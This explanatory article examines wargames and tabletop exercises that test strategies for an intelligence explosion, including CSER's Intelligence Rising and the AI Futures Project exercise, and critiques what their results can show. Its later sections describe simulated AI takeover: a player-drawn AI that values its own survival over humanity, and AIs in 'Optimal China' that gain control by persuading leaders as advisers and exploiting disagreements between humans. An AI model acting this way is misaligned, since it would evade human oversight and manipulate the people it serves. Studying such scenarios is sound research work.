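# Wargames and red-team exercises that test strategies for managing an intelligence explosion

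## What wargames, tabletop exercises and red teams are, and what they test here

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. Wargames, tabletop exercises and red-team reviews look for weaknesses in a plan before anyone has to rely on it. In wargames and tabletop exercises, people play governments, companies or enemies and act the plan out. In red-team reviews, they attack it on paper. Armed forces developed these methods, and research institutes have since applied them to very fast AI progress. *Intelligence Rising*, a role-play game from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, goes back to 2018. In the *"Day After" AGI Games* from RAND, an American policy research institute, policymakers and company leaders practise responding to crises that follow from AGI (artificial general intelligence,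 AI that matches people at most or all intellectual work). RAND reports hundreds of such simulations. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists wargames among measures for governments to consider now.

### How an intelligence explosion would work

I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, described an intelligence explosion in the mid-1960s. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design a better machine. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good's argument depends on this step repeating, with each machine designing the next. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Ord applies the term both to a system that modifies itself and to one that builds an entirely new successor.

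The current version of the argument is based on the supply of researchers. A leading AI company employs a few thousand. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at research and cost about as much to run as today's systems, a single leading developer's compute (its computing hardware and processing power) could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. That workforce would find better training methods, code and data. The company would use the improved systems as researchers almost at once, and they would improve the next generation. New chips and data centres take years to build, so most discussion focuses on gains from software alone.

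A larger workforce does not guarantee faster progress, because good ideas get harder to find. Economists measure the balance between these two effects with r, the returns to research effort. When r is below 1, progress slows even with full automation; at exactly 1, it continues at the same rate; above 1, it accelerates for as long as r stays there. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill, based on historical data from three subfields of AI, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If r held at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance at ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation.

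Progress could be slower because experiments need compute, useful data may run short, some research tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed and report no direct evidence on how much lengthy processes such as training runs would slow progress. The tenfold figure is best read as what would happen if none of these limits applied.

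### How far the automation of AI research has come

According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI systems wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company has an "automated research intern", a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every human workday. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed at least one human intervention, and people still set the research priorities.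 OpenAI wants a full automated researcher by March 2028. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, used the occasion to call for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

Lines of code and hours of agent time measure activity, and OpenAI acknowledges that their relation to research progress is uncertain. There are few outside checks. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found its conclusion inadequately supported. According to METR, the staff survey behind it had too few respondents and questions that were too coarse, and the argument overlooked the possibility that research speeds up greatly before full automation. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic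 employees 4x more productive* disputes Anthropic's estimate that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times what the company had observed. The essay questions Anthropic's measurements of that gain and offers a guess that making researchers' labour about five times faster would be enough. Both critiques give reasons to think that a company could come nearer to an intelligence explosion than its published reasoning suggests, though neither shows that one is close.

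*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop where some experts expected rapid automation and others expected an early plateau. The two groups started from different assumptions about how AI research works, so each could fit the same new evidence into its own view, and better data may not settle the disagreement in time. Participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible, and that it might go on in secret inside companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began operating outside.

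### The strategies under test

Planners cannot check a plan for an intelligence explosion, an AI-driven surge in AI research, against earlier ones, as engineers can check a flood plan against past floods. Nuclear strategists faced the same difficulty after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and some at RAND turned to political-military games. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, a 2021 history of those games, describes how the analysts' idea of a logical response depended on whether they thought nuclear war was possible, probable or almost inevitable. Plans for an intelligence explosion depend on prior beliefs in much the same way, since someone who expects AI progress to plateau will see little reason to support a pause.

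Six strategies come up again and again.

- Keeping a national lead: a government helps its own developers stay far enough ahead of foreign rivals that they can afford to spend time on safety.
- An international pause: states agree to slow or stop frontier development, with verification, meaning checks that every party is keeping the agreement. Anthropic has called for such a mechanism and concedes that one laboratory stopping alone would simply change who leads, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*; the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a longer plan in this family.
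- Deterrence by threat of sabotage: a government warns that it will disable a rival's project if the rival pushes towards superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task), as Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025.
- Containment and shutdown: operators keep a dangerous system on isolated networks, watch what it does and retain the means to stop it.
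- Resilience: governments prepare medical countermeasures, cyber defences and emergency plans so that society can absorb the harm that prevention misses.
- Company commitments: a developer promises in advance to slow or stop when it cannot make a system safe enough.

All six depend on how other people respond, which a written plan tends to leave out. In one small example, OpenAI confined its Astra model to higher-security research environments on 7 August 2026, after preliminary evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class work fell by 59.2% in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed. Allocation to other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the fall, so total use of compute in those workloads hardly changed.

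### Wargames, tabletop exercises and red teams

Much of the field uses a definition from Peter Perla, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses. His *Design, Development, and Play of Navy Wargames* (1987) defines a wargame as a model or simulation of warfare, without real forces, in which events shape the decisions of players on opposing sides and those decisions shape later events. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, calls a later wording of this definition as good as any. US joint military doctrine also emphasizes people making decisions and dealing with the consequences. Appleget, Kline and Burks quote that doctrine to counter what they consider a common mistake in the US Department of Defense, the belief that wargames are computer combat simulations that produce numbers.

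Applied to AI, the definition covers any simulated conflict or crisis in which people's decisions change what happens next. In a tabletop exercise, players in assigned roles discuss how they would respond to a scenario, without operating real systems. The exercise is also a wargame if the organisers let the players' decisions affect later events. If the next event happens whatever the players decide, they can still discover that they lack a telephone number or a legal power, but they cannot learn how an opponent would respond to their moves.

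A red team is a group of people told to attack a plan or system as an adversary would. Military games traditionally call the enemy side Red, and Perla describes a detachment of naval intelligence staff who played it at the Naval War College. He wanted them to know the opponent's doctrine but sometimes depart from it, as long as they explained why. Reviewers who attack a written strategy do similar work without a game.

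AI companies mostly use "red-teaming" in a narrower sense, for tests in which people send a model hostile prompts, or attack the computers it runs on, to see whether the safeguards hold. These tests provide information about the system, but not about what a minister, a chief executive or a foreign intelligence service would do on hearing the result, which wargames are used to study.

Forecasting and scenario writing are less similar to these exercises. A forecaster estimates the probability or date of an event, while a scenario writer describes a possible course of events and decides what every party in it does. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has documented how it built a set of AI scenarios that it describes as "not predictive". Its staff chose nine yes-or-no conditions, such as whether AI had automated AI research and whether a binding multilateral agreement existed,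 which gave 512 combinations. They removed those they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten types. They dropped, for example, an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, because they considered it unrealistic. Players in a wargame could still start that race, and the other teams would have to respond.

### The parts of a game

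The turn described here is invented, but its parts are standard.

The scenario sets the starting position. It is early 2028, and an American laboratory named Northgate leads the field by eight months, with a rival state second. The two governments have a hotline but no agreement on AI. In Perla's account, the scenario also includes the updates planned for later in the game and the instructions to the organisers, which the players do not see.

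Five people play the White House security staff, three play Northgate's management and four play the rival government. The organisers play everyone else, including Northgate's AI system. The teams sit in separate rooms because players can learn little about intelligence and communications from a game in which everyone has complete information.

Play begins with an inject, which is new information that the organisers introduce. In this exercise, a Northgate engineer has told an official that AI systems have done all of the laboratory's research for the past six weeks and that its models are improving several times faster than they were last year. The company itself has told no one.

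Each team now writes down its move, which covers one week of game time. The White House team sends inspectors, asks Northgate for a thirty-day halt and keeps the matter secret. Northgate's managers agree to the halt but quietly copy their best system to a data centre abroad, in case the government seizes the original. The rival team knows only that officials have visited the laboratory twice. It assumes a state takeover has begun and orders a cyberattack on the data centre.

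The facilitator adjudicates, meaning she decides the result of the moves. She asks the White House team which law lets the inspectors in. Nobody can name one, so she rules that lawyers delay the inspectors for four days. She rolls a die to decide whether the cyberattack succeeds, and it does. At the end of the turn, the White House team hears that Northgate has halted its research and that a foreign data centre has reported a break-in, but it has no reason to connect the two.

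In the debrief, which Navy players call the "hot wash-up", the teams find out what the others did and why. Perla advises players to take notes during play, because otherwise they confuse what they thought at the time with what they worked out afterwards. The organisers then write an after-action report, their account of what happened and what should be done as a result.

### What a game can yield

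The Northgate debrief would show that the government lacked a capability it needed, the power of entry. It would also show that two plans conflicted, because the secrecy meant to protect the American lead kept the White House from using the hotline, and the rival drew its own conclusion from the silence. Someone might point out that nobody had thought of asking the operator of Northgate's data centre to suspend the research workload. The players would also have practised making such decisions within forty minutes and with incomplete information.

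These findings differ in strength. A lawyer can check whether the power of entry exists, and the answer doesn't depend on how realistic the game was. The rival's cyberattack is weaker evidence because it resulted from a choice by four people and the roll of a die. Researchers have tested by experiment how well such choices match those of real governments.

A game's design also affects its result. Perla gives the example of naval games, many of which told players that nobody would use nuclear weapons. The players then moved their forces in ways that would be reckless under a real nuclear threat. He preferred to let players ask for permission to use nuclear weapons and have the organisers refuse, which still keeps the weapons out of the game but shows when commanders would have wanted them. Designers of AI games face the same choice over options such as seizing a laboratory or bombing a data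 centre.

Perla describes a wargame as a means of communication. The sponsor gives the players a problem and learns what they think of it from their decisions and comments. Some games are for teaching. Research games are used to develop strategies, identify issues or build a consensus. Their purpose is to study how players make decisions, and the models of combat serve only to move play along. Twenty-four years later, in *Why Wargaming Works*, Perla and McGrady (2011) shifted the emphasis to how a game affects its players. They argue that a demanding game gives people a synthetic experience, because players must make decisions and bear the consequences, with some of the stress that this brings. Planning on paper rarely provides this. They claim that leaders who have had this experience will cope better with a real crisis, even one that differs in detail from the game.

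The economist Thomas Schelling argued that games can expose players to possibilities they would not find through analysis alone. In a 1987 essay, "The Role of War Games and Exercises", which Conversable Economist (2020) quotes at length, he wrote that a person, however rigorous or imaginative, cannot draw up "a list of the things that would never occur to him". An opponent with different aims and information can make a move that the player would never have thought of, and the player then has to respond. Schelling wrote that games also motivate people and let them try out policies they would not yet propose in earnest, but these benefits do not show that an analyst working alone could not reach the same insights.

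Schelling's argument shows that a game can raise a possibility the planner would have missed, but not that the possibility is likely or important. Games do this best when the opponents think differently from the planner. AI policy specialists who have read the same papers may share most of their blind spots, whichever countries they play. Perla and McGrady also warn that players absorb the experience of a game "for good or ill". If a pause collapses in a game because the facilitator assumed that verification would fail, the players may later remember the collapse but forget that it depended on that assumption.

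## Intelligence Rising: 43 role-play games of the race to powerful AI

The people who run a game can come away believing its assumptions, just as players can. Three designers of *Intelligence Rising* ran 43 sessions between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play, and published what they thought they learned about the race to powerful AI. Some of those lessons came from choices that players made freely, but others follow from the rules, a few so directly that almost any group of players would have produced them.

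### From free role-play to a structured game

In July 2017, Shahar Avin of CSER took part in a three-person role-play about the future of AI at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. It "did not end well", according to CSER. He later developed the idea with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher.

At first the game had almost no rules. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes more than 30 events with 3 to 70 players. Players took roles ranging from the military to advocacy groups and could attempt anything, and the facilitator decided the outcome. To keep play realistic but not timid, the organisers suggested that one action in ten should be something the player thought only 10% likely. In one Cambridge game, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the EU. By 2035 in the game, unemployment was 17.1%, a universal basic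 income kept most people content, and sources' confidence that the AGI was safe ranged from 25% to 75%.

The designers found it hard to see patterns in stories as different as these, so in 2019 they wrote a structured version at a five-day workshop. It had four teams: the American and Chinese governments, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and the Chinese technology company Tencent. It also had a technology tree, a diagram of the advances that each new technology depends on, which replaced much of the facilitator's improvisation about research.

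During the pandemic they moved the game online and reduced the tree to two lanes. One covers language and models of the world, and the other covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. They also set formal conditions for winning and losing, and added "concerns", which are harms from new AI applications that teams can use actions to reduce. The 43 sessions used this version, some with the players in one room, and its core rules hardly changed over the four years.

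### How a session runs

A game usually has eight to twelve players in teams of two or three. A session takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Each round represents two years, and CSER reports that games often cover ten to fourteen years.

*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of slides for Intelligence Rising players, outlines the rules. Each team has scores for hard power (military force), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget, plus a number of AI researchers, called "talent". In each round, a team takes two actions, at least one of them in public, and assigns all its talent to basic research or to products and capabilities. The facilitator resolves the moves with six-sided dice, and a 5 or 6 is a success. A game has four to six rounds of about half an hour each.

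A team wins if one of its powers stands three points above the next highest for a full round. It also wins if it safely develops one of the game's two "transformative" technologies. One is AGI, which here means an AI agent that pursues goals. The other is comprehensive AI services, a broad range of specialised AI systems with no single agent in charge. The slides list no way for everyone to win, but everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if a team develops a transformative technology without sufficient safety measures.

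A first round might go as follows. The rules and cards are real, but the scores, choices and dice rolls are invented.

Alphabet puts three of its five units of talent on a card called General Language Model and two on the first card in the other lane. It publicly starts a hiring drive and secretly lobbies American officials against licensing. The Chinese government publicly proposes that all four teams share safety research, while secretly using its cyber power to break into Alphabet's systems. The American government offers visas to AI researchers and opens an inquiry into disinformation. Tencent uses both of its actions to recruit.

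The facilitator rolls one die for each unit of talent, as in the 2019 version of the game. Each die has a one-in-three chance of success. If one success is enough, Alphabet's three dice give it a 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, chance, and using all five would have raised that to about 87%. The dice show 2, 5 and 3, so Alphabet gets its language model. The card gives Alphabet one extra unit of talent and unlocks two more cards: Prompt Continuation, a product worth one point of budget, and Automated Propaganda, a capability worth one point of soft power. The facilitator tells only the Chinese players that their break-in also succeeded. The other players hear about the new model and a generous proposal from Beijing.

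Alphabet starts the next round with six units of talent, so its progress in AI has made further progress more likely. This is a simple form of the feedback behind an intelligence explosion, but the two-year rounds model it coarsely. The year and a half in Chan and colleagues' hypothetical tenfold acceleration would fit inside one round. We can learn from the game how teams position themselves over a decade, but much less about what leaders would do in the critical weeks.

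Near the end of a game, one or more teams usually reach a transformative technology. The facilitator asks whether to deploy it or wait, and a dice roll usually determines whether it is safe. In the debrief, the players say where they disagreed with the facilitator's rulings.

### How the facilitators arrived at their findings

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what the facilitators learned from the games. It addresses what decision-makers need to know about the effects of AI over the next ten years, which storylines and behaviours kept recurring, and how the facilitators' own views changed. The paper appeared as a preprint in 2024 and then in the journal *Futures*.

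Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher were the facilitators. Alexander Saeri, who had not run any of the games, led the collection of their views, though as a co-author he was not independent of the study. He gave each facilitator a summary of their own notes, made after earlier games. The three then listed their answers separately, put them on virtual sticky notes, and sorted and labelled the notes together. They ended up with five main insights, twelve groups of recurring events and eight areas in which their views had changed.

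Much of this depended on memory, because facilitators had completed the standard form for only 17 of the 43 games and had written a client report for about a quarter. They used the form to rank the presence of eleven themes, such as agreements between states and military threats, but the study doesn't include a tally of those rankings or of how the games ended. Instead, it uses phrases such as "most games", "quite a few games" and "a large minority", so readers can't tell how often a race led to war or whether students and AI company staff played differently.

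The players were not typical of the people who would make these decisions. Five sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members are generally very interested in AI risk. Existing groups arranged the others, including seven university courses, seven think tanks or NGOs and four AI companies. The study's list of groups has no category for government officials. In at least 25 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, or were training to. That helps with technical realism, but it means many players probably arrived with similar ideas about how an AI race would go.

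The study prints the recurring events beside the relevant rules, so readers can check where many of the findings came from.

### Racing to the end

When research was public, the technology companies almost always began to race. In most games, governments joined in by funding companies, buying from them, or partnering with them. In a large minority, states competed directly. Companies told governments that safety mattered, but then neglected it until late in the game or tried to get governments to pay for it.

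The rules encourage this. A team wins by getting ahead, and it gets no victory for persuading everyone to slow down. It also has to assign all its talent in every round, though it can choose safety research. Still, the winning conditions can't be the whole explanation, because Avin and colleagues saw much the same behaviour in the earlier structured version, before the designers had formalised those conditions. In almost all of those games, players kept pursuing more advanced AI with all the resources they could spare, even after earlier advances had proved risky. However, that version already made teams compete for scarce talent, which the designers had included to create tension.

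The most striking result is that no team delayed its final deployment because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered the option to wait in almost every game. This is better evidence about players' choices than the racing is, because the players had a real alternative and many of them knew the safety arguments well. However, the end of a game distorts this evidence. A team gains nothing by waiting on the last turn, and a rival may deploy anyway, whereas a real company would still have to live with the consequences of its decision the following year.

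Separate safety rolls also made these endings worse. More than one team often reached transformative AI on the final turn. Each team then rolled for its own system, and a single failure was enough to spoil the outcome. If two systems each have an 80% chance of being safe, the chance that both are safe is 64%, and with three systems it drops to 51%. The Gruetzemacher study is right that several simultaneous deployments could be more dangerous than one, but the games aren't evidence for this, because the separate rolls build that result into the rules.

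### Agreements that fail

Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop transformative AI jointly. More often, the two sides negotiated hurriedly near the end and failed to find terms both could accept. When they did sign an agreement, one side often defected, and the game ended in cyberattacks or military conflict.

Some of those defections came from the "defection check", which facilitators could use after an agreement. They asked each party privately whether it would comply or try to cheat, and made cheating easier or harder depending on how much effort the parties had put into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity chose to cheat. The players made that choice themselves, but the facilitator had just reminded them that they could. With four parties, it also takes only one to break the agreement. The result suggests that people in competitive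 roles will cheat when offered a private opportunity, but it doesn't establish how often governments would look for one or how well real inspections would deter them.

The players' neglect of inspection is more informative. Companies in the game often secretly broke their public promises, yet teams rarely prioritized auditing the laboratories. The rules allowed audits, but teams had only two actions a round, so they may have neglected audits partly because each one meant giving up something else. Real governments also have limited attention, but they can take more than two actions in two years.

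### Theft and attack

Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events. Teams that had led for hours often discovered near the end that a rival had taken their work. It was surprisingly common for one bloc to lead in AI research while the other led in cyber power. The side with less cyber power sometimes pooled its defences and still lost the dice roll.

The game's design explains much of why theft is so common. Cyber power is one of only four scores, the technology tree includes an autonomous cyber weapon, and secret actions make theft attractive. The rate of theft in the games is therefore not a good estimate of the rate at real laboratories. But however often theft happens, the games show how it can undo other plans. A country that has restrained its own companies or carefully built a lead can lose the benefit in one move.

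Gruetzemacher and colleagues also observed that building up cyber power was often more destabilising than building up armed forces. They suggest this is because rivals can see an army growing, while a team can build cyber power in secret. The game's rule on secret actions creates this difference. The rule is reasonable, since real hacking tools are easier to hide than tanks, but it means the observation results from the designers' judgement.

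In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacked to stop the leader from reaching transformative AI, which made the facilitators considerably more worried about war. They argue that a state without guarantees of its future independence could see a rival's deployment of it as a threat to its existence and feel justified in taking enormous risks. They came to think that agreements protecting the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic states were critical wherever one AI system was likely to dominate. They also became more accepting of China winning a race, provided that Western states kept their autonomy.

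The facilitators' explanation is plausible, but the winning conditions would produce the same behaviour without it. More than one team can reach transformative AI, but a team that expects to miss it and has no decisive lead in any of the powers gains nothing by holding back. It therefore has little to lose by attacking, whereas real leaders would risk their cities, armies and own lives. To learn whether fear of domination drives the attacks, the designers would need to run games in which second place was tolerable, and the study reports none.

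In around a third of the most recent games, competition for compute led China to seize the factories of TSMC, Taiwan's leading chipmaker. Losing those chips slowed American AI research but didn't stop it. That result depends partly on the facilitators' assumption that TSMC's new plant in Arizona would be producing chips by 2026 or 2027. They later acknowledged that a delay to 2028 could make the real setback worse.

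### Companies, governments and elections

The American companies in the game often worked with the US government, usually in return for something such as lighter regulation, but they also often deceived it. Chinese companies co-operated much more closely with their government. Nationalisation was also easier in China, which gave it an advantage.

The facilitators' own rules created much of that advantage. When the American government tried to nationalise a company, they required extra dice rolls to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge, but they treated nationalisation in China as acceptable. These assumptions about the two political systems are defensible, but a game built on them can't provide independent evidence for them.

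Part of the pattern came from the players' beliefs about China. The Chinese government and Tencent began as separate teams, but their players often spent most of the session around one table, planning together without being told to. Most players were in Europe or North America, and the list of locations includes Singapore but not China. The study's observation that China acted more consistently and responsibly than the United States also depends on these players' beliefs. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that players' confidence in a role may not match their accuracy.

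Governments generally reacted late. The designers built this into the game, since companies' advances create new concerns each round unless a government acts early. But the rules didn't determine which concerns government players would notice. Some kept working on misinformation and data protection while companies pursued mass automation or transformative AI. In some games, a government acted firmly on safety early and then lost interest. The players made these choices themselves, so policymakers could reasonably ask whether they would do better.

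The evidence on elections is much weaker. Every second round, the facilitator rolled dice for an American election, taking account of factors such as unrest and foreign interference. The study reports that the American team was often preoccupied with elections, but this rule largely explains why. It also reports that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted agreements badly. That depended on how the players portrayed the new president, and the facilitators noticed that even Americans were not good at switching quickly between the parties. In March 2025, Gruetzemacher told Axios that race conditions were "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States", and that this was happening at the time. He may have been right about events, but the games are weak evidence for the claim because the players supplied their own expectations of Republican presidents.

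### What the good endings had in common

Good endings almost always involved co-operation between teams with strong reasons to compete. Prospects were best when players recognised the problem early, built trust over several game years and reached an agreement with strong verification. Pausing before transformative AI also frequently helped, because it left time to check safety, though the facilitators call such pauses "perhaps less realistic" than other moves. These pauses came before the final deployment decision, which no team ever postponed. Almost every game had at least one team that championed safety, but that alone wasn't enough for a good result.

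The findings are unsurprising because, under the rules, unsafe AI defeats everyone, safety research takes talent and time, and conflict destroys both. A pause must therefore improve the odds unless somebody uses it to cheat. The games are more useful for learning when players agree to co-operate. Avin and colleagues had found that agreement came more easily when it started early, when players were already inclined to co-operate, or when a serious accident or an unsafe technology gave them a common threat. The later games fit the first condition. But a government can't learn from this how to get an early agreement from a rival that doesn't want one.

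### Separating the rules from the choices

A designer can find out whether a rule produced a result by changing that rule and playing again. A version in which all four teams could win together would show how much of the racing depends on the winning conditions. Leaving out the defection check would show whether players cheat without being prompted. Each comparison would need enough sessions to rule out chance, and someone would have to record outcomes the same way every time.

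The designers could have made one such comparison. In 2023 they added a "Policy Tree", which brought newer research on governing advanced AI into the game. If government players still reacted late even with those policies available, a lack of ideas would be a less likely explanation. But the study excludes the games that used the Policy Tree, so it can't test this.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. The facilitators designed the game, ran it, supplied the data and helped write the paper. They were similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they regularly exchanged lessons, so agreement among three of them does not amount to three independent observations. The game also focuses mostly on large companies, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that start-ups were producing some of the best AI systems. Other kinds of players had little effect in the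 early free-form games, which is one reason the designers kept to governments and large companies. The paper calls for other teams to run games so that the results can be compared, and the AI Futures Project is among the groups that run their own.

The designers also admit that they set AI progress faster than they expected, because they wanted players to take rapid change seriously while the political world remained recognisable. To their surprise, the timetable turned out to be closer to real progress than they had intended. That counts in favour of the technology tree, but it doesn't show whether the players' political decisions were equally realistic.

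The designers added a separate mechanism for compute to the game at a participant's request. By 2025, according to Axios, the company teams could include OpenAI or DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that now manages the game, has also worked on Science 2030, a simulation about scientific research rather than the AI race. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge*, a session with Google DeepMind and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, describes the simulation as a way to test the next five years of AI in science.

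The facilitators believe that playing can change people's minds a great deal, and that players leave with more humility about planning and more respect for cybersecurity. They say they base this on conversations during and just after games, and they promise a more rigorous study using surveys and interviews. CSER also describes surveys before and after play, with academic publications to follow.

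## Players' accounts of games that run up to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, runs a tabletop exercise about the critical months that the two-year rounds of *Intelligence Rising* skip. Play usually continues until someone builds superintelligence, and one player plays the AI. Outsiders know about individual games mainly from players who chose to write about them.

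### How the exercise works

The exercise takes its setting from *AI 2027*, a scenario that the project published in 2025. In it, AI systems become better than the best human researchers at improving AI, and superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. The scenario has two endings, one of them terrible for humanity, and which one happens depends on the choices of groups such as the American and Chinese governments. Players in the exercise can reach other endings.

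According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, play begins in April 2027. An American company has just built an AI that writes software better than any person. China has stolen the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let someone else run a copy. Research is speeding up on both sides. The organisers start here because they consider it the last point in their scenario that comes close to a robust prediction. They think governments are unlikely to intervene heavily before then, but will consider extreme moves afterwards.

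A session takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. In June 2025, the AI researcher Steven Adler described one session in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*. Each round lasted half an hour and covered a few months, and AI improved at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. If a round covers three months, the players have about an hour and a half of discussion before superhuman AI arrives.

The project has run the exercise more than 30 times, for players who included congressional staff, journalists and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most games end with superintelligence. In some, the governments hardly react and the leading company ends up with the power. Whether the AI follows human intentions varies from game to game. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few include a world war. The organisers' page doesn't give a count of these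 outcomes.

Because the pace is fixed, the players can't discover that research gets harder as it goes on, or that a shortage of compute holds it back. The exercise assumes an intelligence explosion, and the players explore how people respond to one. The cyberattacks are also less surprising than they sound, since the game opens with a successful theft.

The project drew on more than a dozen earlier exercises, with hundreds of participants, to write *AI 2027*, and the exercise now opens with that scenario. If today's players make the same moves as earlier ones, they may be following a story that the earlier players helped to shape, so the 30 games are not independent tests of how an intelligence explosion would go.

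### Adler's afternoon as a misaligned AI

Adler played the AI in a game with about a dozen people. Other players took the roles of the President of the United States and the President's chief of staff, and one man represented everybody who works on AI safety. The AI became more capable each round, including at training still more powerful systems.

Adler began by rolling dice to determine the AI's values. The roll produced an AI that was not evil, but would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity if it could not have both. Such an AI is called misaligned, because its goals differ from what its developers or users want. The dice reflect his and the organisers' view that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want, so the first powerful ones might turn out well or badly by luck.

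Drawing the AI's goals by chance, rather than letting its player choose them, keeps the other players from assuming that the AI is an enemy and exposes them to several kinds of AI over many games. But the number of disasters then depends partly on the odds the organisers set. If four of the six faces of a die gave the AI dangerous goals, and an AI with such goals defeated the human players half the time, the AI would take over in a third of all games. The players' decisions affect only how often a dangerous AI succeeds. Adler's game is therefore no evidence that real AI will value its own survival above people.

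Players may still fail to co-ordinate between teams, but because there are so few of them, the exercise probably also understates how hard it would be to co-ordinate within a team. Two people can settle American policy by talking to each other, whereas a real government would have departments, courts and rival advisers. One player represents all the safety researchers, so the game leaves out disagreements among them.

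Adler titled his account "A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk". Perla and McGrady would expect a game to change a player's thinking, but that change doesn't show that the game was accurate.

### Two games about a pause

Another player took part in two games that began with opposite assumptions about who wanted to stop.

In the first game, the American government was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the organisers expect the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. The set-up resembled the organisers' Plan A, which Semafor's *View* summarises as the United States and China co-operating on a temporary pause in frontier research. The humans won easily because the pause succeeded.

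In the second game, "Optimal China", China was this time the worried and competent power, and it considered both human extinction and American dominance through AI unacceptable. The companies, the safety researchers and Europe behaved as the players expected them to in reality. The AI player drew goals from a range that included aligned, misaligned and mixed goals, and the AIs won easily.

The player attributed this to China having much less leverage, since the United States had more compute and more international influence. When the United States proposes a pause, China's alternative to a deal is probably that America wins the race, so almost any agreement that gives China a share of the future is better. In the American-led game, China could not even persuade economic partners such as Brazil to support its counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose Washington.

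When China proposes the pause, it is asking the United States to give up a race that American leaders expect to win. Their answer depends heavily on how likely they think an AI takeover is. As an invented example, suppose they value winning the race at 100 and a takeover at zero, and put the chance of a takeover at 5%. Racing is then worth 95, while a safe agreement that gives them half the benefits is worth 50, so they refuse. They would accept only if they thought a takeover more likely than not. China, which expects to get very little from losing the race, would accept the same agreement at once.

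Even if China put all its resources into closing the compute gap and led the United States in safety, it could still have nothing to offer a leading power that didn't care about takeover. On these numbers, China could gain leverage by raising the American estimate of the risk. Convincing evidence that the leading AI was misaligned might help Chinese negotiators more than additional chips would.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, agreed that China's position was rough but thought it could have played more boldly. He wanted to try again with a China that pushed harder for a deal early on. This was difficult because the game began only about nine months before superintelligence. With several more years, a government with the same aims might build alliances or offer concessions that no team could arrange in three or four rounds.

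### Why the two games are not a controlled comparison

The pause worked in the American-led game and failed in the Chinese-led one, but the leading country may not explain the difference. The games also had different players, the facilitator made different decisions during play, and the AI player drew new goals each time. In "Optimal China" the AI wanted power very much, within some ethical limits. The humans in the American-led game had a stronger government, but they may also have had an easier opponent if the AI happened to draw milder goals.

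Chance alone could also have produced the pattern. If humans and AIs were equally likely to win any game, a human win followed by an AI win would happen a quarter of the time. To isolate the effect of American leadership, the organisers would need to assign players at random, start every game on the same date, give the AI the same goals and play each version many times.

Written scenarios make it easier to hold conditions constant, because their writers control every move. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* changes two main things about *AI 2027*, including how its misaligned AI behaves, and deliberately keeps the same timeline. But it also makes alignment slightly easier, the American government somewhat more competent and AI persuasion more important. Two live games, where no one has that much control, will therefore differ in many more ways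 than their titles suggest.

Anyone can check the argument about leverage by asking what each government would get without a deal, and it would still hold if "Optimal China" had ended differently. The game added an example of people who wanted a pause trying to get one from the weaker position and not finding a way.

The easy victory in the American-led game is less encouraging for supporters of a pause than it looks, because the game's designers assumed a frightened, capable American government that wanted an agreement. The players never had to bring about such a government, which is arguably the hardest part of the plan.

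### How the AIs won

In "Optimal China", the AIs gained much of their influence by giving advice. The player who described the game concluded that an AI could effectively take over by persuasion quite early, when it was very good but not yet superhuman at it. Once AI advice is good enough, a leader who refuses it will lose to rivals who accept it, so everybody important ends up with an AI adviser. In the game, the AIs then used every disagreement between humans to advance their own goals.

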